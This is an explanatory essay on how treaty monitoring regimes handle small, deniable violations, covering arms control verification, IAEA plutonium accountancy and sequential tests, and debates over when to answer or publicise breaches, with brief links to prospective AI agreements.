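# How monitoring regimes should treat small, deniable violations of international agreements

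## What counts as a small, deniable violation?

A small, deniable violation is a breach of an international agreement that, taken alone, has only a minor direct effect on the other parties' security and that the violator can plausibly dispute. For example, a government might submit a report late, leave a missile off a declared list, or fail to declare a laboratory experiment, and have an explanation for it. States that limit their weapons by treaty need some assurance that the other parties are doing the same, but that assurance is rarely complete, and governments have no settled way of treating such breaches. A government that responds to every suspicion will eventually accuse an innocent party and may lose a treaty it values over a minor breach, but ignoring every suspicion may invite worse violations. Most of the experience with this problem, and most of the vocabulary for it, comes from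 nuclear arms control, but the problem would also arise in any agreement between states to limit advanced artificial intelligence.

### From data to decision

Monitoring is the gathering of data that bear on whether a party keeps an obligation. The data might be satellite photographs, seismic records or an inspector's count of the missiles at a base. Verification is the whole process of using such data to judge whether the party complies. It ends in a compliance judgement, which is a decision by a government or an international body on whether the party has kept its obligation. The response is whatever anyone then does about it, from asking a private question to leaving the treaty. Edward Ifft, a former American arms control official, uses "verification" more narrowly in *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005), to mean only the judgement itself, which officials make at the political level. He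 notes that popular usage also includes the data-gathering.

Under the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each side collected data with its own satellites and other systems and decided for itself whether the other was complying, according to UNIDIR (2019), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. No independent organisation gathered data, settled disputes or enforced the treaties. Instead, the treaties set up consultative commissions, standing bodies in which the parties raise and settle compliance questions, usually in private.

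Under New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, inspectors from one country visited the other's bases, picked a missile at random and counted the objects on its front end through soft covers that hid the warheads' design. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, explains the procedure in detail in *The New START Verification Regime* (2020). Inspectors under bilateral treaties may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", Ifft writes, partly to keep the visits civil and partly because a judgement may need information that inspectors cannot get at the base. Governments make that judgement and decide how to respond. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, the United States went on observing its limits until the treaty expired in February 2026, a choice that NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, describes with little sympathy.

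Treaties with an international inspectorate divide the work of checking and judging compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that under nuclear safeguards, states declare the amount and location of all nuclear material in their territory, and international inspectors check these declarations. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its Board of Governors, a committee of member states, decides whether a state has complied and can report it to the UN Security Council, whose decisions are binding. The Board reported North Korea in 2003, but the Council had taken no action when Ifft wrote two years later.

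In principle every member state still judges for itself. Ifft asks how a country like Bolivia is supposed to judge a technical question about Iran, and observes that many smaller states leave the matter to the inspectorate. In some treaties even the monitoring depends on a vote. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, a state that wants an on-site inspection must persuade 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) reports that a state that fails may have to pay for the preparations and may lose its right to ask again. These risks would make a government with only a slight suspicion hesitate to request an inspection.

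### Small by what measure?

A breach can be small because it does little harm to anyone's security, or because it departs only slightly from the legal text. A breach that is small in one sense may be serious in the other. Suppose two neighbours sign a treaty that bans every missile able to reach the other's capital and requires 48 hours' notice before either side moves its permitted, shorter-range missiles. One of them keeps a single banned missile in a shed, with no crew. This breaks the treaty's central rule but leaves the neighbour hardly less safe. The other gives only 24 hours' notice before moving sixty permitted missiles towards the border. This is a slight departure from the text, but the missing day may be the warning time on which the neighbour's defence relied.

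Lawyers tend to judge the seriousness of a violation by the treaty's text, while defence ministries tend to judge it by its effect. "Small violation" usually refers to effect, meaning a breach that, taken alone, does only minor direct harm to the other parties' security. Such a breach can still be what treaty law calls a material breach, which includes the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A missile hidden in a shed might well qualify. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty but whose military value Americans disputed, shows that this overlap can occur in practice. The qualification "taken alone" matters because a state may use salami tactics, gaining through a series of steps that are each too small to provoke a strong response.

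A breach that would not worry lawyers or generals can still become politically important. Ifft sorts violations into three groups. The first are technical or unintentional, such as missed deadlines and mistakes by field commanders. The second have little substance but become important because the press or Congress takes them up. The third have real military significance. A government may be unable to settle a violation in the second group quietly, even if it wants to.

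### Four ways to deny

An accused state can deny that the act happened, blame someone else, call it unintentional, or claim that the rule allows it. *Technology and politics*, a chapter of the physicist Allan Krass's 1985 SIPRI book on verification, gives examples of most of these defences.

The most familiar kind of deniability is doubt about what happened. Washington and Moscow each accused the other of breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear explosions. SIPRI lists these accusations as good candidates for cases where evidence was misread and no violation occurred. It also includes the American "yellow rain" charge that the Soviet Union or its allies had used toxic weapons in Indochina and Afghanistan.

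That charge also raised the problem of attribution, or establishing who carried out an act and whether a state is responsible for it. Proof of a toxic attack would not by itself have shown whether Soviet forces or an ally carried it out. The same problem arises wherever private firms can commit the violation, since a government can say that the firm acted without its knowledge.

Intent is harder still, and sometimes the innocent explanation is true. In 1975 it emerged that CIA researchers had hidden samples of biological toxins, against President Nixon's explicit order to destroy them all. This put the United States out of line with the Biological Weapons Convention, although its president had tried to comply. In other cases everyone agrees on the facts but disputes the purpose. Ifft gives Iran's nuclear programme as the obvious example. The test ban avoids this problem by forbidding only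 the explosion. Preparations for a test are legal, and clear evidence of them does not even entitle another state to request an inspection.

Vague wording can also make a violation deniable. The SALT II agreement of 1979 let each side encrypt telemetry, the flight data that a missile transmits during a test, except where encryption "impedes verification", but it did not specify when that was the case. According to SIPRI, when the Americans complained, the Soviets reportedly asked them which data they needed. The Americans were reluctant to answer because doing so would have revealed how their intelligence agencies collected and read the signals.

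A violation can be deniable even when it is visible. The Soviet Union, for example, openly encrypted its telemetry while others were trying to read it. Deniability depends on both the quality of the evidence and how much of it the accuser can safely reveal, and intelligence services will seldom reveal all of it.

### What monitoring has to find

No monitoring system finds everything, so governments need a standard for what is good enough. American officials in the 1970s spoke of "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration preferred "effective" and meant something stricter by it, but both standards share the core requirement that monitoring reveal a militarily significant violation in time for a response. A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to harm another party's security unless that party reacts in time. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*,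 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior arms control adviser, said the United States had to detect such a violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

Nitze defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 on this basis. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher 1988) reports his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 January 1988, in which he conceded that the Soviets might hide some missiles and that no verification regime could rule this out. But he said they could keep a "clandestine, militarily significant force only at great cost and risk", and that its reliability would decline steadily because they could not flight-test the missiles. Three weeks later, the former CIA director William Colby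 told the committee that the Soviets could hide one weapon or several, but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times 1988). Both men were asking senators to accept a total ban that the Soviets could break on a small scale without being detected.

SIPRI argues that the larger a violation is, the harder it is to keep secret. A state hiding 500 long-range missiles would need crews, warheads, a command system and years of silence from everyone involved. SIPRI offers this as a working hypothesis until somebody produces a plausible counterexample, and biological weapons look like one. Greg Thielmann's *New START Verification* (2010) points out that the Soviet Union was soon violating the 1972 biological weapons convention, which had no verification provisions, on a massive scale. The hypothesis is more plausible for large objects under close watch than for work that fits inside an ordinary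 laboratory.

Even for missiles, the line was less firm than it sounded. Senator Jesse Helms told the same hearing that American defence intelligence estimated the Soviets had up to 300 more missiles than the 650 Moscow had declared. Nitze replied that the agencies' estimates varied and that the declared figures fell broadly within their range. The line also shifts with the size of the arsenals, because twenty extra warheads would matter little in an arsenal of thousands but a great deal in an arsenal of thirty.

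Nitze's standard specifies what monitoring must be able to find but does not cover smaller violations. A system good enough to reveal a hidden force of a hundred missiles will sometimes find just one. That missile could be a stray, a test of whether the other side would detect it, or the first of the hundred. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative institute in Washington, attacked the reading of this gap under which violations that bring no significant advantage are irrelevant. It argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that existing arrangements had failed to deter them.

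Monitoring can produce false alarms, which signal violations that did not take place, and missed violations, which are breaches the system fails to signal. A breach is often missed because it is below the detection threshold, the smallest breach the system can find with a stated reliability. Nitze's standard deliberately allows for missed violations if they are small, but it does not cover false alarms, of which there were many during the Cold War. Ifft recalls enforcers who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites.

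### "After Detection—What?"

Effective verification also assumes that someone will respond to violations. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, from the INF debate, states outright that the ability to detect violations and respond to them deters the other side. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had questioned the assumption about response in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, during talks on a nuclear test ban. In the article, which Brad Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé argued that a state which expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" will not fear detection, however probable.

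If, for example, monitors caught 90% of violations and the injured states responded to 20% of those caught, a violator would face a response 18% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 20%.

Iklé thought governments had reasons not to respond to a violation. The injured state may prefer to pursue long-term policies than quarrel over one evasion, people around the world forget violations quickly, and a violator can exploit the weaknesses of international organisations. He also doubted that restoring the old military balance would deter anyone, because a violator would gain if undetected and be no worse off if caught: "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought deterrence required punishment through higher military spending and an end to negotiated restraint, and that the injured side had to show it was willing to accept the cost and danger of both.

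This answer is demanding even for a secret nuclear test. It is close to useless for a small violation, because punishing the violator would hurt the injured state more than the breach did, and the violator knows it. Ambiguity also makes it easier not to respond. SIPRI quotes a critic of the SALT agreements who believed that Moscow chose violations just unclear enough for Washington to explain away. SIPRI was sceptical, and remarked that if the Soviets had been trying to cheat in secret, they had done it exceptionally badly. But the critic was right that a government that would rather not respond can use the violator's excuse to justify doing nothing, whether or not the violator intended this.

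Roberts returned to Iklé's question forty years later. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with commissions, inspectorates and councils that Iklé had not foreseen. Roberts still concluded that "the problem itself has changed hardly at all", and several of the changes he lists make it harder to respond to small, deniable breaches. The line between legal and illegal conduct had blurred, above all in biology, where treaties permit defensive work but forbid offensive work. Treaties with many members had also made it harder to tell whom a violation harms. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's breaches, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's, so members may be unwilling to act against cheating that doesn't threaten them. Other countries had also come to trust American evidence less after episodes such as yellow rain, although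 Roberts suspects that some allies disputed the evidence because that was easier than acting on it.

Roberts's main cases, Iraq and North Korea, involved open, large-scale defiance, so they are less useful for judging a late notification or a stray missile. The Iraq case also looks weaker now. Roberts described Iraq's illicit weapons programmes as a present military threat and cited continuing reports of renewed work. Iraq had obstructed inspectors, but Ifft notes that nobody found the weapons after the 2003 invasion.

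## How can a monitor tell a small violation from measurement error?

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the instruments are good. Suppose inspectors check 100 sites in each of ten periods, and 10 of those 1,000 checks involve a violation. The monitoring system detects 90% of violations and gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. It will detect 9 of the 10 violations, but it will also raise about 50 false alarms (5% of 990). Only about 15% of its alarms will therefore correspond to real violations.

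The base rate, which is the share of cases that contain a violation, is 1% here. If it were 50%, the same alarm would be right about 95% of the time. Nobody knows the true base rate for most treaties, so governments rely on their opinion of the accused state instead. Two governments can therefore reach opposite judgements about the same alarm even if both read the instrument correctly.

Making the system less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it also misses more violations. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% on the same instrument lowers the share of violations it catches from 90% to about 73%. If 10 of 1,000 cases are violations, that means roughly 7 true alarms and 10 false ones.

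A second sensor with the original error rates does better if the monitor acts only when both sensors raise an alarm. About 8 violations and only 2 or 3 innocent cases trigger both, so a double alarm is right about 77% of the time. Missed violations rise from 1 to about 2.

This calculation is valid only if the two sensors err independently, and often they don't. An unusual but legal operation at a site may set off both, or technicians may have calibrated both against the same faulty standard. If half of the first sensor's false alarms come from causes that also always trigger the second, a double alarm is right only about 24% of the time. Sources of information can also depend on one another. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complains that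 international inspectors at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel, share an analytical laboratory with the company they are inspecting. He worries that this makes tampering possible.

### The plutonium ledger

Nuclear safeguards are the field where people have treated small violations most mathematically, because a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder can lose it a little at a time. The method is nuclear material accountancy, which resembles a shop's stocktaking. The operator divides the plant into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically measures what is there. The IAEA, in its 2022 safeguards glossary, gives the material balance as:

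MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is the material added, Y is the material removed, and PE is the stock the operator measures at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and ships 690 kg, then 110 kg should remain according to the records. If the operator measures 107 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

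When nuclear material comes in countable items such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. When the material is liquid or powder, a nonzero MUF is normal because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the pipes. MUF can even be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

Inspectors compare material unaccounted for (MUF) with its standard error, which combines the uncertainties of all the measurements in the balance. If nothing is missing, about 95% of balances fall within two standard errors of zero. A MUF of 3 kg would be unremarkable if the standard error were 2 kg, but alarming if it were 0.5 kg. The threshold for raising an alarm depends on how many false alarms the inspectors will accept. The IAEA's 2001 glossary put the usual false-alarm rate at 5% or less, and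 the 2022 edition gives 1% as its example.

The agency also defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The concept plays roughly the same role in safeguards as a militarily significant violation does in arms control, with the advantage that inspectors can measure it.

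Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect the loss of such an amount. The 2001 glossary gives one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium ready for use in a weapon, three months for the same materials inside irradiated fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. The agency may allow more time if it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

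### When the error is larger than a bomb

At a large plant, the standard error can be many times the significant quantity. Lyman reports a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for Rokkasho, a plant designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller assumed one full stocktaking a year and used the IAEA's expected measurement error for such plants, 1% of the plutonium passing through. His result implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium, so the standard error is about 75 kg, or more than nine significant quantities.

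Miller multiplied this error by 3.29 to find the smallest loss that accountancy can reliably detect. The multiplier is the sum of two margins. The alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero to keep false alarms at 5%, and a loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above that threshold to be caught 95% of the time. For Rokkasho, the smallest such loss was 246 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the agency's own measure. Taking 8 kg in a year would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

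Lyman is a critic of the plutonium industry, but the 1% figure behind this estimate comes from the IAEA. The agency set it in the 1970s from operating experience, and its 2022 glossary still listed it. The figure describes the accuracy a plant should achieve in normal conditions, so a very well-run plant may do better. The estimate also covers only accountancy. Inspectors use seals and cameras as well, and a diverter who could hide 8 kg in the accounts would still have to get the material past those devices.

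One remedy is to balance the plutonium accounts more often, so that less plutonium passes through the plant in each period and the measurement error is smaller. According to Lyman, Miller calculated that weekly balances could reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so in practice the operator has to keep the plant running and estimate how much plutonium is in the equipment, a method called near-real-time accountancy.

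A leak at the THORP plant at Sellafield in Britain tested near-real-time accountancy, which the plant's operator and the European inspectorate had described in 2001 as fully operational there. The leak, from a pipe, eventually spilled a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The accounts showed the first sign of trouble in March 2005, eight months after the leak began. This was before any of the plant's safety instruments detected it, although several of those were faulty and nobody had been trying to hide the loss.

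### All at once or a little at a time

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone removes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, a form of salami tactics in which small removals add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period.

A diverter can take a lot of material from one container or a little from many, and inspectors need different measurements to detect each. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 8 kg of plutonium in each. If the diverter empties one container, even the crudest instrument would reveal the shortfall, but by the IAEA's sampling formula inspectors must check 90 containers to have a 90% chance of including that one. If the diverter takes 80 g from every container instead, any container the inspectors pick will be short, but by only 1%, which a rough measurement will miss. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification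 and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that inspectors therefore combine quick, rough checks of many containers with more sensitive measurements of a random sample.

A diverter can also keep truthful records and let the missing plutonium appear as material unaccounted for (MUF), hoping that the standard error is large enough to hide the loss. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". A single balance may not expose it, but a series of balances can, because random errors partly cancel when added together, while repeated losses add up.

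Suppose someone removes 2 kg a month from a plant whose monthly balance has a random standard error of 4 kg. After n months the total loss is 2n kg, while the standard error of the total is only 4√n kg. For a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms, the loss must reach 3.29 standard errors, so 2n must be at least 3.29 × 4√n, which takes 44 months.

| Months | Plutonium lost (kg) | Standard error of the total (kg) | Chance of an alarm |
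|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 13% |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 26% |
| 12 | 24 | 14 | 53% |
| 24 | 48 | 20 | 79% |
| 44 | 88 | 27 | 95% |

The diverter has a significant quantity after four months, when the chance of an alarm is about one in four. By the time detection is nearly certain, the diverter has taken 88 kg. Adding up small losses does eventually reveal the diversion, but in this example it takes far longer than the one-month goal.

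### Page's test

The calculation above assumes that the monitor knows when the losses began and tests the total only once. A real monitor doesn't know the starting date or how long to wait. If it tested each month's balance separately at a 5% false-alarm rate, a compliant plant would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm in 44 months.

With a sequential test, the monitor decides each time new data arrive whether to raise an alarm or keep watching. Cobb (1981), in *Sequential Tests for Near-Real-Time Accounting*, found such tests particularly well suited to nuclear accounts, and *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* compares them with tests that give a result only on fixed dates. The best-known sequential test is the cumulative-sum test, or cusum, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in the 1950s.

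The monitor keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each month it adds that month's MUF and subtracts a fixed allowance, commonly half the monthly loss it most wants to find. If the score falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. With an allowance of 1 kg and a threshold of 20 kg, a run of invented balances might look like this:

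| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUF (kg) | 3 | −4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Score (kg) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 21 |

The alarm comes in month nine, although no single month would have triggered one. With a standard error of 4 kg and a 5% false-alarm rate, a single balance has to reach 6.6 kg. The allowance stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The reset prevents a few years of apparent gains from offsetting later losses, which could hide a diversion.

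Raising the threshold again reduces false alarms but delays detection. By a standard approximation, these settings would produce one false alarm every 12 years on average at a plant with no diversion, and would detect a loss of 2 kg a month after about 17 months. With a threshold of 33 kg, false alarms would fall to about one every 70 years, but the average delay would rise to 30 months. A large allowance suits abrupt diversion and a small one suits protracted diversion, so no single setting is best against every pattern of loss. A monitor can run several tests together, and Burr and Hamada (2014) applied a joint cusum test to sequences of material balances.

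### When the scale is always wrong the same way

This all depends on errors varying randomly from month to month. A scale that always reads slightly high produces a systematic error, or bias, which repeating the measurement does not reduce, according to the IAEA's glossary. A cusum test cannot distinguish a bias of 2 kg a month at a plant with no theft from a theft of 2 kg a month. A bias of the same size in the opposite direction completely hides such a theft.

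Inspectors can estimate a bias by measuring a sample whose content they already know, but some uncertainty about it will remain. Suppose that in the earlier example they know the bias only to within a standard error of 1.5 kg a month. The uncertainty from the bias then grows in proportion to the stolen total, by 1.5 kg for every 2 kg taken, so past a certain point better calibration improves detection more than another year of data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of detection never rises above about 38%, however long the inspectors wait. To eventually reach 95%, they would have to know the bias to within a standard error of about 0.6 kg a month.

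Such errors led to a dispute between the IAEA and the operator of a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. Lyman writes that powder collected inside the plant's equipment after it opened in 1988, and by 1994 its MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator had an instrument for measuring the trapped plutonium in place, but biases contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken a bomb's worth, and asked the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the plutonium inside. The operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public in 1994. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

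### Recording without accusing

The Tokai dispute lasted for years, but inspectors had a way to pursue a shortfall without calling it a theft. The 2001 glossary defines a "discrepancy" as any mismatch within the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe. A discrepancy of one significant quantity or more becomes a possible "anomaly", a category that also covers broken seals and refused access. If nobody can explain a discrepancy, the agency may conclude that material is missing, but judging that the state has broken its agreement is a further step.

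Other monitoring regimes could use the same approach for small, deniable violations. Inspectors would log every irregularity, ask for an explanation, and test the running total. No government would have to accuse another over a single 3 kg shortfall that is probably measurement error, and a state that repeatedly took 3 kg could not rely on each shortfall being too small to pursue. The parties would need to agree on the allowance and the threshold in advance. Otherwise, an accuser could choose whichever test its rival had failed.

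Monitors need to verify an operator's explanations for a discrepancy before subtracting the explained amounts from the total. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as discarded waste, that an operator can use to set material unaccounted for (MUF) at any figure it likes if nobody verifies them. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged a cumulative difference of 206 kg between the plutonium that should have arrived in spent fuel at its Tokai reprocessing plant and the plutonium the plant had measured. Some months later it cut the figure to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to discarded fuel casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. He reports no evidence of diversion there or at the Tokai fuel plant, but he argues that the IAEA's reluctance to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations let them linger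 for years or even decades. Monitors that log discrepancies without setting deadlines for resolving them may end up ignoring them.

Lyman would also accept more false alarms to catch more diversions, and compares them to the extra searches that airline passengers have tolerated since 2001. The comparison is weak if an alarm leads directly to a public accusation, which has far more serious consequences than a bag search, but much stronger if it leads only to another measurement.

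Plutonium accountants can also add up discrepancies because they measure them all in kilograms. A late notification and a stray missile have no common unit, but a regime can still count events of the same kind. If honest parties send an average of two late notifications a year, chance alone would lead one to send twelve or more in three years only about 2% of the time. A count that high would justify asking the party about its procedures, which may simply be bad.

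### Intent and authorship

Nuclear material accountancy covers only declared material, so it cannot by itself find a secret plant supplied from elsewhere, just as auditing declared data centres would not find undeclared computing. Even for declared material, it can show that some is missing but not why. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) defines diversion as the use of nuclear material for a purpose that the agreement prohibits, which is hard to apply because a material balance cannot show purpose. The IAEA's definition for states with comprehensive safeguards is easier to apply because it also includes removal from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to prove that the material went into a weapon.

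A government programme, a dishonest employee and a leaking pipe can all leave the same gap in the accounts, so the gap alone doesn't show what caused it. Lyman points out that the IAEA has no formal authority over theft by groups inside a country, which is the responsibility of the state's own accounting and control system. If 8 kg of nuclear material disappears, inspectors therefore depend on the government for much of the explanation, even though they may suspect it of taking the material.

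## Should every small violation be answered?

After a monitor has ruled out measurement error, a government still has to decide whether a small violation deserves an answer. In the 1990s, scholars of international law and politics argued over a broader version of this question. The managerial school regards most breaches as problems for the parties to solve together. The enforcement school expects states to cheat when they gain from it, and thinks ambitious treaties will fail unless someone makes sure cheating leaves them no better off. Neither school wrote mainly about deniable breaches, and both drew on trade and environmental treaties as well as arms control.

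### Why states break rules they meant to keep

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments rarely set out to break a treaty. They trace most breaches to unclear rules, states' limited capacity to do what they promised, or the time large changes take. They treat these explanations as legal defences, so if the other parties accept one, no violation has occurred. Their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995) makes the same case at greater length.

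American research on missile defence in the 1980s shows the problem with an unclear rule. The Reagan administration wanted to build a space-based system, but on the traditional reading, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned tests of such a system's "components". A Pentagon legal unit checked each planned test against detailed internal rules and usually found that the device lacked the power to count as a component. But the Pentagon kept those rules secret, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the features that made a test legal. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

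Limited capacity is more common in environmental agreements. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption as required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help, so punishing them would not have produced the missing figures.

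But a deliberate violator can offer the same excuses, and nobody knows what share of breaches is deliberate. Chayes and Chayes admit that they assume states tend to comply and have not shown it. They ask how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Limited capacity is also a weaker excuse for many arms control breaches because, as they point out, any state can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere.

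Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give the enforcement school's answer in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, using the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20%, which is hard to blame on vague wording or poor administration. Two American aircraft carriers were also about 3,000 tons over the treaty's limit of 33,000, but their case is less clear because the US Navy relied on a clause allowing extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. A government that looked only at tonnages could not have distinguished the use of a loophole from deliberate misreporting.

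### The cost of accusing the wrong party

In the earlier example of 1,000 inspections, if a government made an accusation after every alarm, most of its accusations would be false. A falsely accused state may stop cooperating with inspectors or look for grounds to accuse the other side. Chayes and Chayes, quoted by Downs and colleagues, warn that the risk of a long series of retaliations will often far outweigh the harm of overlooking a minor breach.

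How sure a government should be before it accuses another state depends on how the harm of a false accusation compares with the good of a true one. Let p be the probability of guilt, G the good that comes from accusing a guilty state, compared with saying nothing, and H the harm from accusing an innocent one. An accusation does more good than harm on average when pG > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(G + H). If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the government needs to be more than 80% sure. In the earlier example, a single alarm was right 15% of the time and a double alarm from two independent sensors 77% of the time, so neither would be enough.

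But this is an argument against accusing the state, and a government can ask it a private question instead. Suppose a mistaken question does only a tenth as much harm as a well-founded one does good. The government then needs to be only about 9% sure of a violation, so one alarm is enough. These ratios are invented, and a real government would have to guess at its own, but evidence too weak to justify an accusation can still justify a question.

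### When publicity invites imitation

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing violations, which most writers on international institutions have assumed strengthens the rules, can also weaken them in two ways. Under what they call the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns of many violations concludes that breaking the rule carries less stigma than it had thought. Sociologists and economists have similarly found that taxpayers and members of juvenile gangs underestimate how often others break rules when the breaches are hard to see. Under the threat mechanism, a state that learns a particular rival has broken the rule breaks it too, in self-defence.

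Carnegie and Carson put these mechanisms into a game with three states. An enforcer learns that state A has broken a rule, but state B doesn't know. The enforcer can reveal the breach and threaten to punish A, or hide the breach at a small loss to itself. If A would give in, revealing the breach restores compliance and gives B no reason to break the rule too. If B would keep the rule anyway, revealing the breach does no damage. Hiding the breach is the enforcer's best choice only when A would not back down and B would break the rule if it found out.

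To test this, Carnegie and Carson examined 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes active after 1967, using declassified American documents to establish what officials expected. Washington hid what it knew about five of them (Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and Iraq before 1990) and publicised the other eight. All 13 decisions fit the prediction, although they concede that Washington had several other reasons to hide Pakistan's programme.

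By 1969 American officials believed that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or weapons of their own, and that countries further away would lose interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and Nixon agreed with Israel's prime minister to keep the arsenal secret. South Korea's programme could also have set off others, but Washington had enough influence over Seoul to expect that it could stop the work. American officials warned potential suppliers, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to withhold loans and military aid, and South Korea suspended the programme in 1976. Brazil seemed unlikely to yield, but officials did not expect its neighbours to build bombs in response,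 so they saw little reason for secrecy.

The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed about publicity, but much weaker evidence that those officials were right, because nobody can observe what Egypt or Japan would have done if Washington had announced Israel's arsenal. The secrecy was also incomplete, since *The New York Times* reported the arsenal in 1970. Carnegie and Carson also count private sharing with other governments as publicity, so their cases do not isolate the effect of a public accusation.

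The cases are also whole weapons programmes, and several belonged to states that had never signed the treaty. The threat mechanism should be weak for a small violation, because the breach does little direct harm. The pessimism mechanism may matter more, since small violations are likely to be numerous. A government that published every late report and stray missile could convince the other parties that nobody takes the treaty seriously.

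Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that secrecy has the opposite danger. If states know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, they may suspect cheating even where there is none, and the enforcer cannot reassure them because it would have the same reason to hide the next violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had progressed. Carnegie and Carson think it plausible that fears of enforcers hiding violations helped persuade states to give the IAEA more power.

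### Protecting the source

An accuser usually has to show evidence, and the evidence may reveal how the accuser got it. If a government quotes an intercepted call, the other side will stop using that line. Keeping the source may be worth far more than accusing the other side of a small violation, particularly if that source is the best hope of detecting a larger one later.

Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) describes how a government can give its intelligence in confidence to an international organisation equipped to protect it, as states have done with the IAEA. The organisation can then use the tip to direct its own inspections. If the inspectors find the problem themselves, nobody needs to publish the original evidence. However, member states have to trust inspectors who may be acting on material those states cannot see, and the government that supplied it may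 have chosen only what suits its case.

### One step further into the water

The best-known argument for responding comes from the American economist and strategist Thomas Schelling. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argues that a threat to respond is usually vague about small cases, so a rival can start with a breach too small to provoke a response and increase it gradually. His example is a child whose parents have told him not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he starts to wade, and before long his parents are asking him not to swim out of sight.

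The tactic works best when the injured side compares each step with the previous one. Suppose a government ignores any rise in a rival's arsenal of less than 5% a year. A rival that starts at the legal limit and grows by 3% a year would be 34% over the limit after ten years without triggering a response. If the government instead measured the excess against the original limit, the rival would pass 5% in the second year.

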